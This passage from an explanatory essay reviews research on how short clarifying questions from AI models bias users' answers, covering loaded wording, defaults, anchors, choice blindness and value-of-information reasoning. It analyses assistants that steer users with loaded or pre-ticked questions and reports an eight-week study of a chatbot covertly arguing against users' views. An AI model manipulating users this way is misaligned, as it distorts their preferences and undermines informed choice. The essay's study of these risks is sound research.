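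Salganik also describes a survey in which New York's city government showed residents two ideas at a time for making the city greener, asked which was better, and let them add ideas of their own. The survey started with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and suggested 464 new ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents. City officials had prepared their list carefully, but it left out most of the ideas people liked best. An assistant that writes a menu in a second or two will probably leave out more. For the traveller, "Flight A or Flight B?" leaves out flying the day before, using another airport, or breaking the journey with a night in a hotel.

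The order of the options matters too. People reading a list tend to favour the first options (a primacy effect), while people hearing one read aloud tend to favour the last (a recency effect), because those are the options they have thought about most or remember best. Order effects are well documented, but Schwarz and Hippler (1990) wrote in *Response alternatives* that it was hard to predict which effect would appear when. The safest guess is that Flight A gains a little from being at the top of the screen, and Flight B from being mentioned second by a voice assistant. With only two options, neither effect should be large.

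Adding an option can also change how people choose between the others. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and people split evenly. When the choice included a third camera at $470, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% the cheapest. The middle option is easy to justify as a compromise. If the assistant adds a 12-hour flight for $1,900, few travellers may want it, but Flight B will look like the moderate choice. Schuman and Presser found a similar effect in attitude surveys, where more people take a middle position when it is listed than volunteer it when it isn't.

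People may also stick with a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as a recommendation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a state where they were or weren't automatically organ donors. When being a donor was the default, 82% agreed to be one, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a much smaller gap, 73.5% against 62.5%, with 69.7% agreeing when there was no default.

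The default made no overall difference to whether people wanted to hear about surveys (60.5% against 61.1%), but it did affect how many asked for information about organ donation (50.2% against 37.3%). People may have cared more about the surveys, or had clearer preferences about them, since online workers are paid for taking them. Defaults sometimes seem much more powerful outside the laboratory. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison from the early 1990s, when car insurance included the right to sue by default in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey. In Pennsylvania, 75% paid the higher premium to keep the right, while 20% in New Jersey paid extra to add it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, so the default might not explain the whole gap.

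These results matter for the ChatGPT shopping questionnaires that Ptacek collected, nearly all of which arrived with options already ticked. His data don't show how many buyers would have ticked the same boxes on a blank form. If the assistant ticked Flight B in advance, the consultant who flies the route every month would probably notice and correct it, but the first-time traveller might assume the assistant had a good reason.

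### Anchors and scale ranges

An anchor is a number or example that pulls later judgments towards itself. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tested 55 business students with an obviously irrelevant anchor. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that much for each of six products. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $56.

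Nearly all the students also valued the keyboard more highly than a cordless trackball, whatever their number was. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec call this "coherent arbitrariness": the overall level of the prices is arbitrary, but the prices make sense relative to each other. A system that checked a user's answers for consistency would therefore not detect that their overall level was arbitrary.

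How well anchoring replicates depends on what people have to judge. Klein and colleagues tested anchors on facts such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and found very large effects, with *d* between 1.17 and 2.42. The evidence is weaker for prices. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the social security procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. An anchor seems most likely to matter when people have little idea of the right number. People are more likely to know roughly what a keyboard costs than what an hour of their own time in an airport is worth.

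Answer scales can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported in 1985, Germans said how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours, and the other ran from up to two and a half hours to more than four and a half. Only 16.2% of people given the first scale said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the second. In a commentary printed alongside Monin and Oppenheimer's, Schwarz and Fritz Strack explain that people remember everyday habits poorly and have to estimate. They assume that the researchers built the scale around what is usual, so they use its range as a guide.

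Klein and colleagues found nearly the same effect as the original study (*d* = 0.49, compared with 0.50). Schwarz and Strack objected that the replication had reused the scales from 1980s Germany, even though Americans in 2013 watched about five hours of television a day, which would make both scales too low. Klein and colleagues replied that most of their participants were students, who watch less, and that the effect had hardly changed anyway. This is mildly bad news for an assistant, because it suggests that a scale can influence people even if it fits their habits badly.

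Suppose the assistant asks, "How much extra would you pay for a shorter trip?" and offers one of these lists:

- up to $50, $50 to $100, $100 to $150, more than $150
- up to $150, $150 to $300, $300 to $450, more than $450.

Flight B costs $240 more. Paying that much extra falls in the top category on the first list, where it seems unusually free-spending, but in the second-lowest category on the second list, where it looks thrifty. A traveller who hasn't decided how much extra to pay could pick a middle category each time and end up on Flight A after the first list and Flight B after the second.

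### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory may explain several of these effects. Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug usually want much more money for it than other people would give up to get one. They suggest that people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why should I keep it?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" The order matters because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other. Owners start with reasons for keeping the mug, while people choosing between a mug and cash start with reasons for taking the cash.

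To test this, Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had people list their thoughts while deciding on a value. Owners and choosers produced different reasons in a different order, and the reasons predicted their prices. When the researchers then had owners start with reasons for preferring the money and choosers start with reasons for preferring the mug, the gap in prices disappeared. Changing the order could also create a similar gap between people who didn't own a mug. This is better evidence than the thought lists alone, because when people were only listing thoughts, they might have settled on a price first and then thought of reasons to justify it.

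In the same year, Elke Weber, Johnson and colleagues applied the theory to decisions about waiting. People were less patient when asked whether they would delay receiving a gift certificate than when asked whether they would bring a later one forward. Reversing the order in which they listed their reasons eliminated the difference.

The flight question can take either form. A traveller asked "Would you travel seven hours longer to save $240?" is considering a delay, so they probably think first about why arriving early would be good. Asking "Would you pay $240 to arrive seven hours sooner?" prompts them to think first about why they could put up with the longer trip. The traveller in the earlier example has three reasons to choose Flight A and two to choose Flight B. If recalling the reasons for one flight means they can then recall only one for the other, starting with Flight B gives two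 reasons to one for B, and starting with Flight A gives three to one for A.

Query theory and the extra weight people give to losses both predict that people will lean towards the flight the question starts from, so this result alone wouldn't show which explanation is right. The order-reversal experiments favour query theory, but no one has tested them on the scale of Many Labs. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large national sample. The only one that failed to replicate tested whether people judge themselves by how easily examples come to mind. Query theory makes a different claim, but both rely on subtle features of how people remember things, so the failure is a reason for caution.

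The order of separate questions can have a similar influence. In Many Labs, people were more willing to let North Korean reporters into their country if they had first answered whether North Korea should admit theirs, though the effect was modest (*d* = 0.30). If an assistant asks "How important is it that you arrive rested?" just before showing the flights, it leads the user to think of the reasons for Flight B first.

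### Who is asking

People also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. They may want to please the person, or to look sensible, generous or well informed. This pressure should be weaker with a machine, and survey researchers have found that people admit more embarrassing things in a web form than to a human interviewer.

But a machine may not remove the pressure altogether. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings if they answered on the same computer than if they answered on a different one or on paper, as if they were being polite to it. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023, people no longer did this. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. Her result for desktop computers might not apply to chatbots,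 which talk in full sentences, apologize and express enthusiasm.

The apparent source of a statement also affects how people judge it. Klein and colleagues showed people a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. People agreed with it more when they thought it was Washington's, although the effect was fairly small (*d* = 0.32) and stronger in the United States than elsewhere. The study varied who made a statement rather than who asked a question, so it is only indirect evidence about micro-queries.

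"I've found you a great connection! Shall I book it?" combines several of these pressures. The assistant has done some work, seems pleased with the result and has made its recommendation clear. A traveller may reasonably say yes because they trust the recommendation, but they may also say yes only to avoid seeming ungrateful, and the assistant would record the same answer. If an employer can see the answers, the traveller might instead feel pressure to choose a cheap flight to look careful with money.

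### Why brevity matters

In conversation, people assume that what someone tells them is relevant, and they use it to fill in what the speaker left out. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgment in a Social Context*, applies this idea to questionnaires. He argues that when the answer options or a neighbouring question affect people's answers, those people are often just trying to understand what the researcher means.

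In a 1991 study, Strack, Schwarz and Michaela Wänke asked German students for their opinion of an "educational contribution", a proposal they had made up and did not explain. Some students had just answered a question about tuition fees in the United States, and others a question about government grants for students in Sweden. Those asked about grants were more favourable to the proposal. The earlier question was the students' only clue to whether they would pay the contribution or receive it.

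Even the numbers on a scale can change how people interpret its labels. Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, on a scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the matching values from −5 to 0. People seem to have taken "not at all successful" to mean outright failure when the scale had negative numbers, and not merely a lack of achievement.

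A micro-query leaves out a lot of information, so users rely more on its wording and answer options. The layover question has eight words, and "exhausting" is the only one that tells the traveller anything about what the layover is like. If the screen also showed two fares and two durations, the traveller would have four facts to weigh against that word. Similarly, if the assistant asks "What's your budget?" and offers nothing above $1,000, the traveller may conclude that $1,000 is a lot to pay for this route.

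Short questions also have advantages. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) summarizes survey research on satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of thinking the question through. People satisfice more when questions are long or complex, or when they are tired late in a survey. A single short question avoids most of that fatigue, but it interrupts someone who wants to get on with a task, which gives them a different reason to answer quickly. The experiments above support the idea that people rely on small cues when they have little else to go on. They didn't compare short and long versions of the same biased question, though, so we don't yet know how much brevity itself adds to the bias.

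### From surveys to questions during a task

The closest evidence on micro-queries comes from Chandrashekar and colleagues, who asked people a one-line question about future surveys. People answered in seconds, and their answers determined whether the researchers would contact them. The results show that one word can turn a large majority into a minority, and that a default sometimes has no effect. Ptacek's questionnaires come from a real assistant, ChatGPT, and show what it asked and ticked, but not what buyers would have answered otherwise.

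Nearly everything else comes from surveys or laboratories, where people often judged imaginary situations. The television scales concern habits and the crash films concern memory, so applying either to preferences requires a further inference. The Many Labs results differed little between the laboratory and the internet, or between the United States and other countries, so assistants' users are probably as susceptible as the people in the experiments. But we can't tell from these results how users behave halfway through a task of their own.

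Users could well be less susceptible to a question's wording than study participants, because they have a stake in the outcome and often know more about their situation than a participant knows about an invented disease. But any bias that remains is usually harder to detect than in a survey, where everyone gets the same flawed question and researchers can measure the bias by comparing it with another version. When a language model writes a new question for each user, one traveller may read about an "exhausting layover" and the next about a "$240 saving", and the effect of the wording on their answers will look like a difference in taste.

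The table lists the typical errors, using the two flights as an example. The directions are predictions from the experiments above, not measurements of how travellers behave.

| Route | Typical error in a micro-query | Likely direction of bias | Record when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" | Towards Flight B, unless the wording is so strong that the traveller discounts it | Poor for the crash verbs; good on average for "forbid" and "allow", but very variable |
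| Gain and loss framing | "Would you pay $240 more to arrive sooner?" | Towards Flight A, the starting point | Good for the disease problem, at about half the original size |
| Agreement | "Shall I book the faster flight?" | Usually towards "yes"; sometimes towards "no", especially with negative wording | Mixed, including in direction |
| Missing options | Offering only Flights A and B | Towards the listed flights, even if another would suit better | Similar result in New York's survey |
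| Order of options | Always listing Flight A first | Towards the first option on a screen, or the last one heard | Well documented but hard to predict |
| Middle option | Adding a 12-hour flight for $1,900 | Towards Flight B, as the compromise | Not part of Many Labs |
| Default | Ticking Flight B in advance | Towards Flight B | Present in two of three recent tests, and smaller than in the original |
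| Anchor | Mentioning a $500 upgrade before asking what a shorter trip is worth | Towards higher amounts, and so Flight B | Strong for unfamiliar facts, weak for prices |
| Scale range | Offering amounts that stop at "more than $150" | Towards lower amounts, and so Flight A | Strong, but for habits and not preferences |
| Order of reasons | Asking about arriving rested just before showing the flights | Towards Flight B, whose reasons come to mind first | Supported by a few experiments; a related memory effect failed |
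| The asker | "I've found you a great connection! Shall I book it?" | Towards what the assistant seems to want | Politeness to desktop computers failed; chatbots may differ |

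## What does answering a question change afterwards?

Answering a question can also change what people do and think later. After tapping "Flight B", a traveller may come to value fast flights more, and may check the booking less carefully because the assistant asked. Psychologists have studied such after-effects since the 1950s, mostly without using computers. In stricter tests by other researchers, some of the effects held up well and one almost disappeared.

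### Predicting what you will do

Asking people about an action changes how likely they are to do it. Researchers call this the question-behaviour effect. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which researchers phoned people and asked them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. When people were actually asked to collect a few days later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. In a 1993 marketing study of more than 40,000 people, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported that asking whether someone intended to buy a car raised later purchases by about a third.

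The average effect is much smaller than Sherman's. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015; in print 2016) pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.24. It also found signs of publication bias. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter evenly around the average, but here they clustered on the high side. This suggests that small studies with disappointing results were never published. Filling in 18 studies that seemed to be missing lowered the estimate to 0.15. A second meta-analysis, *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), put the effect at 0.14 and found that it was smaller in the more carefully controlled studies.

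Commenting on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) explained that null results are especially likely to go unreported in this field because researchers often test the effect as a side experiment inside a larger study. In their own earlier review, which covered only randomized trials on health, they had found an effect of 0.09.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated that review and found an average effect of 0.06. For six of the trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide a null result or report only the favorable ones. Those six trials, with about 59,000 people in total, showed no effect on average. In the largest, researchers sent letters about bowel cancer screening to nearly 40,000 people and included a questionnaire with half of the letters.

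The last column of the table converts each estimate into a percentage, on the assumption that half of the people would have done the thing in question without being asked about it.

| Review | Evidence | Effect | Share who act after being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, all kinds of behaviour | 0.24 | 59% |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | 116 tests plus 18 estimated ones | 0.15 | 56% |
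| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests, all kinds of behaviour | 0.14 | 56% |
| Earlier review by Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomized trials, health | 0.09 | 54% |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized trials, health | 0.06 | 52% |
| The same, preregistered trials only | 6 randomized trials, health | −0.02 | 49% |

The evidence doesn't rule out an effect. The results of the six preregistered trials differed by more than chance would explain, and the 22 trials that Miles and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias showed an average effect of 0.07. The health trials are also weak evidence about shopping, where Wood and colleagues found their largest average effect (0.34). But that figure comes from the same literature in which effects shrank under stricter testing. Wood and colleagues also found that the effect was less than half as large in the field as in the laboratory, and that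 it faded with time.

We also don't know why the effect occurs. One proposal is that a question brings people's attitude to mind, so they are more likely to act on it. Another is that people feel uncomfortable if they don't do what they said they would. A third is that imagining an action makes it seem more likely. If so, the effect should be larger for actions that are easy to imagine, but Wood and colleagues found a smaller effect for these actions. They also found little support for the other proposals.

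Most micro-queries have little chance to produce this effect. If the traveller picks a flight and the assistant books it, there is no later action for the question to influence. The effect matters more when a shopping assistant asks, "Are you planning to replace your running shoes this month?" and the user still has to decide whether to buy any. Even if users who were asked this bought more shoes, the question might only have reminded them that their old pair was worn out. Rodrigues and colleagues think the most important comparison still to be made is whether asking people about something changes their behaviour more than reminding them of it does.

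### Liking what you chose

A micro-query usually asks for a choice, and choosing something may make people like it more. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956. He had women students rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and then let each of them choose one of two products to take home. When they rated everything again, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has just given up a good toaster can ease that discomfort by deciding that the toaster was less good than they had thought.

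For more than 50 years, psychologists treated experiments like Brehm's as evidence that choices change preferences. Then, in 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings of chosen and rejected products would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is only a rough measure of how much someone likes a product, and the person's choice gives more information about what they liked all along. Sorting the products into "chosen" and "rejected" therefore partly sorts them by what people already preferred.

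Suppose that a traveller gives two hotels a 6 out of 10. Their real liking for each hotel is fixed at either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the first rating was too coarse to show which. They choose the hotel they really like more, or pick at random if there is no difference, and then rate both hotels again, this time accurately. There are four equally likely cases:

| Real liking for the two hotels | Chosen hotel | Rejected hotel |
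|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **5.5** |

On average, the chosen hotel's rating rises from 6 to 6.5 and the rejected one's falls from 6 to 5.5. This looks like Brehm's result, even though the traveller's liking for the hotels did not change.

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice can't cause any gap between the two ratings in this group, because it comes after both. They ran the experiment and found a gap. This left open whether the gap is larger when people choose before the second rating.

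Choosing between two things can change how much people like them. Keise Izuma and colleagues asked people to choose between foods either before or after rating them a second time, and found that ratings of the rejected foods fell further when the choice came first. Tali Sharot and colleagues made sure that the choice contained no information about what people already liked. They told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too quickly to read, but showed them only meaningless symbols, and asked them to pick one. Participants then learned which destination they had supposedly picked, and rated it more highly than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't rise.

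In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 experiments designed to meet Chen and Risen's objection and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40. So choices probably do change preferences by a moderate amount, although the experiments from before 2010 couldn't have shown it. The change can also last: Sharot and colleagues could still measure it two and a half to three years after people had chosen between holiday destinations, but only for choices people had made themselves.

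Most of these experiments measured ratings, and people can rate a destination slightly higher without ever booking a trip there. For an assistant, the more immediate problem is that one answer can influence the next. Brehm found the largest shifts when the options were close, and an assistant is most likely to ask about close options, since it could have settled the others without asking. If the traveller had no clear preference between the flights and tapped "Flight B" because the layover sounded exhausting, they may like fast flights a little more afterwards. When the assistant asks about the next trip, even in neutral words, they may choose the faster flight again. The assistant might then take the second answer as confirmation of the first, although the first had helped to produce it.

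### Defending an answer you never gave

People may even adopt a preference because they wrongly believe they expressed it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which extends this research to people who compare AI responses for training. Many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man mentioned the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

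Choices between faces are trivial, and two faces can be hard to tell apart, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead. They asked people in a park to rate statements in a survey on a clipboard, such as one saying that governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of email. A hidden patch of glue then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. People noticed between a third and half of the reversals at the time, a higher share than with the faces, but 69% missed at least one of the two. Many of them argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

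People who didn't object when they were handed the wrong photograph may have been too polite, or unwilling to admit a mistake. Wu cites pupil-size research suggesting that some people notice a swap without mentioning it. This explanation works less well for changes that show up later. When Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces a second time, those who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected.

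The best evidence on lasting change comes from two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues in 2018, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the reversed answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who also had to explain the opinion they supposedly held, so people seem to have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

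An assistant can attribute a false answer to its user without a card trick. The pre-filled shopping questionnaires that Ptacek collected can do this whenever a buyer submits one unchanged. An assistant with a memory can also say, "Since you prefer shorter flights, I've left out the long layovers", after the traveller has only tapped "yes" to a loaded question. A traveller who doesn't object has accepted a statement about themselves that may not be true. The experiments suggest that many people wouldn't object and that some would come to agree with the statement, but they don't show how common this is with assistants. A traveller who gets the wrong flight has a good reason to speak up, while nobody in the laboratory had to live with the wrong photograph.

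### Checking the result less carefully

The after-effects discussed so far concern what people want. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues investigated whether people also check an assistant's work less closely if it has asked them questions first.

The participants were 180 people recruited online, most of whom used AI tools daily or weekly. Each worked through three everyday problems, such as finding an apartment or planning a night in New York. Every problem had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. Half the participants received the assistant's recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts.

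Each person received three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, someone buying earbuds for cycling needed a pair that let in the sound of traffic. The assistant asked whether they would rather have earbuds that couldn't fall off or a pair that fitted in a pocket. If they wanted earbuds that couldn't fall off, one of the faulty recommendations was a pair with secure hooks, which matched that preference, but with noise cancelling, which blocked out the traffic. The requirement to hear traffic stayed on the screen the whole time.

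In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | .024 |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | .039 |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | .034 |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | .003 |
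| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | .14 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | .075 |

After answering questions, people accepted more recommendations, and the increase was similar for correct and faulty ones. The gap in acceptance rates between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people told good plans from bad ones about as well in both cases. They also spent about a third less time reading after answering questions. They felt that the assistant understood their needs better and that they had less need to double-check its plans, although they didn't trust it more in general.

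In the last two rows, fewer people named the fault after answering questions, but with this many participants, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that people accepted more faulty plans, but doesn't establish that they overlooked more faults.

A comparison among the people who had answered questions is more worrying. They accepted 60% of the recommendations when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, compared with 43% when it was in the third part, which no question had covered. They accepted the faulty paragraph itself 72% of the time, compared with 59%. They also named the fault less often when a question had covered that part, 23% of the time against 37%, and this difference was statistically significant. After settling one aspect of the earbuds with the assistant, people may have felt that it had dealt with the earbuds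 altogether.

People may also have accepted more recommendations because the plans suited them better, a less troubling explanation that the design can't rule out. The assistant used people's answers to personalize the parts it had asked about, and chose at random between the two options everywhere else. Without questions, about half of the paragraphs would have gone against what the person wanted. With questions, only the third part, which the assistant hadn't asked about, could do so, or about one paragraph in six. Requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%, so better fit could account for up to eight of the 14 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

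The same problem affects the comparison between parts. A paragraph that a question had covered always matched the person's choice, while the other matched it only about half the time. People may have found the fault in mismatched paragraphs because they disliked them and so read them more closely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better match. Adding a group that received equally well-matched plans, based on preferences given a week earlier, could help separate the two.

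For users of real assistants, the distinction matters less, because questions and personalization come together. The traveller going to a sister's wedding might answer a question about the layover and receive Flight B, as requested, but on a date when it lands the morning after the dinner. The assistant has then followed the preference but broken the requirement, in the part of the plan that the traveller is now least likely to check. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should run extra checks on those parts. However, participants in their experiment chose earbuds and hotels they would never have to pay for, and people may check a flight to a real wedding more carefully.

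### Do small effects add up?

The one long experiment on a similar kind of influence suggests that the total effect of many micro-queries can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one by the number answered. The total matters because someone who uses an assistant every day may answer thousands in a year, and it might be large if each one nudged their preferences slightly in the same direction.

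In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They modified one group's chatbot to argue covertly against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds. The covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of one and 21 percentage points.

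The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. An assistant that asks questions chooses the subject itself and has the user's attention for a few seconds. The chatbot also argued against opinions people already held, whereas a preference between two flights may be only seconds old and easier to change. But the chatbot presented arguments, which a micro-query hardly has room for. Some of these differences could make micro-queries more influential than the chatbot, and others less, so we can't infer from the experiment how much a year of slightly loaded questions would change a person's taste in flights. To find out, researchers would have to follow travellers for months, ask some of them neutral questions and others loaded ones, and then see which flights they book when no assistant is asking.

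## When is a question worth asking, and which one?

Asking users about their preferences can prevent mistakes an assistant would sometimes make, such as booking the wrong flight, but each question takes time and can bias both the answer and what the user does next. To choose between asking and acting, an assistant can weigh these drawbacks against the question's value of information, which is how much the answer should improve the decision on average. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed this idea in the 1960s, and some recent AI systems use it to decide what to ask.

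### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant can take several actions *a*, and *U*(*a*) measures how good each would be for the user. If the user may give any of several replies *r* to a question *q*, the value of asking it is

VoI(*q*) = E<sub>*r*</sub>[ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*) | *r*] ] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*)]

where E stands for an expected value. Before the minus sign is the average result if the assistant hears the reply and then takes the action that looks best. After it is the result of the action that looks best without asking. The question is worth asking if the difference is larger than its cost. If the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user replied, the difference is zero, however much it would learn about the user.

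Take the choice between Flight A ($900, 21 hours) and Flight B ($1,140, 14 hours), and suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two types of traveller. A price-first traveller values an hour at $20, so the seven hours that Flight B saves are worth $140 to them. Those hours cost $240, so booking Flight B by mistake costs this traveller $100. A time-first traveller values an hour at about $56 and the seven hours at $390, so booking Flight A by mistake costs them $150. The assistant puts the chance that this traveller is price-first at 0.7. Its options have these expected losses:

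- book Flight A without asking: 0.3 × $150 = $45
- book Flight B without asking: 0.7 × $100 = $70
- ask, get an accurate answer, and book accordingly: $0.

If it doesn't ask, the assistant should book Flight A. A perfectly answered question is therefore worth $45, less the cost of interrupting. The ten seconds it takes to answer cost even a time-first traveller only about 16 cents. Broken concentration matters more, and so does the delay, since the traveller may have put their phone away and the fare may rise before they reply.

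The value of asking falls quickly as the assistant becomes more certain. If it were 95% sure that the traveller was price-first, the same question would be worth $7.50, and at 99% it would be worth $1.50. The value also depends on the stakes. A traveller who values an hour at $36 prefers Flight B by only $12, so asking could gain them very little, even if the assistant had no idea which flight they preferred.

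### When the wording sways the answer

Now suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" and the wording leads a share *s* of price-first travellers to say yes. The assistant takes the answer at face value and books Flight B, which costs each of them $100. If time-first travellers still answer accurately, the expected loss after asking is 0.7 × *s* × $100, and the question is worth

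$45 − $70*s*

before the cost of interrupting. The table also shows how many of the travellers who say yes are really price-first, which matters if the assistant stores the answer.

| Share of price-first travellers swayed (*s*) | Value of the question | Price-first travellers among those who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 | 0% |
| 0.2 | $31 | 32% |
| 0.4 | $17 | 48% |
| 0.64 | about $0 | 60% |
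| 0.8 | −$11 | 65% |

At *s* = 0.4, the question is still worth asking for this booking, but almost half of the profiles that now list "prefers shorter flights" are wrong. Above about 0.64, the assistant would do better not to ask. Only a very bad question would reach that level, but such a question is conceivable. In the experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, adding "Do NOT" to a one-line question cut the share of people who ended up on the mailing list by roughly two-thirds.

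A leading question does the most harm when it steers people away from the assistant's best guess. Suppose the assistant instead asks "Would you like to save $240?", and this sways a share *t* of time-first travellers towards Flight A. The question is then worth $45 × (1 − *t*), which never falls below zero. At worst, everyone gets Flight A, which the assistant would have booked anyway.

An assistant that knew *s* was above 0.64 would recognize that a "yes" was too weak a reason to book Flight B. It would book Flight A whatever the answer, so the question would be useless but harmless. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that asking cannot make the expected result worse if the assistant has the same actions available before and after the answer and interprets the answer correctly, leaving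 aside the burden of the question itself. But to interpret "yes" correctly, the assistant would have to know how many people the word "exhausting" sways, and it has no data on that if it has just written the question. Neutral wording, which the next section covers, is a more practical way to keep *s* low.

### If there is no preference to find

All of this assumes that the traveller was price-first or time-first before the assistant asked. The proof by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues makes the same assumption, because it covers only questions that change what the assistant knows but not the value of each action to the user.

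If the traveller forms the preference while answering, the 0.7 is no longer the probability of a fact about them. The share *s* also loses its meaning, because we can only say that a question swayed someone if they would otherwise have given their real answer. Researchers could still measure how much the answers to two wordings differ, but they couldn't tell which wording was right.

Even the losses become unclear. The traveller in an earlier example valued an hour at $45 when choosing between flights but at $25 when naming a price. Flight B leaves them $75 better off than Flight A would if an hour is worth $45, but $65 worse off if it is worth $25. The formula requires a single number for how good Flight B is for this person, and their answers give two with opposite signs.

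The traveller's satisfaction afterwards is an unreliable measure of the question, because choosing something can make people like it more. A question that steers travellers towards Flight B would help to create the satisfaction that seems to justify it, and a company that tuned its questions for satisfaction could end up with persuasive ones. A safer standard is something the question can't change, such as whether the traveller stayed within their budget and was awake for the wedding dinner. The formula remains useful when most of the possible loss can be measured this way. It leaves out any benefit the traveller gets from thinking the choice through, which is discussed in a later section.

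### Letting a language model choose

The easiest way to choose a question is to tell a language model to ask a good one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and told it to write the question that would reveal the most. Depending on the version, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge.

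They tested it with 388 people, who spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they'd like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some people answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had told it.

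Open-ended questions led to better predictions than the other methods for articles and emails, and did about as well as written descriptions for the bread. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. The advantage was partly speed. In predictions made after the full five minutes, GPT-4's questions generally still did better, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

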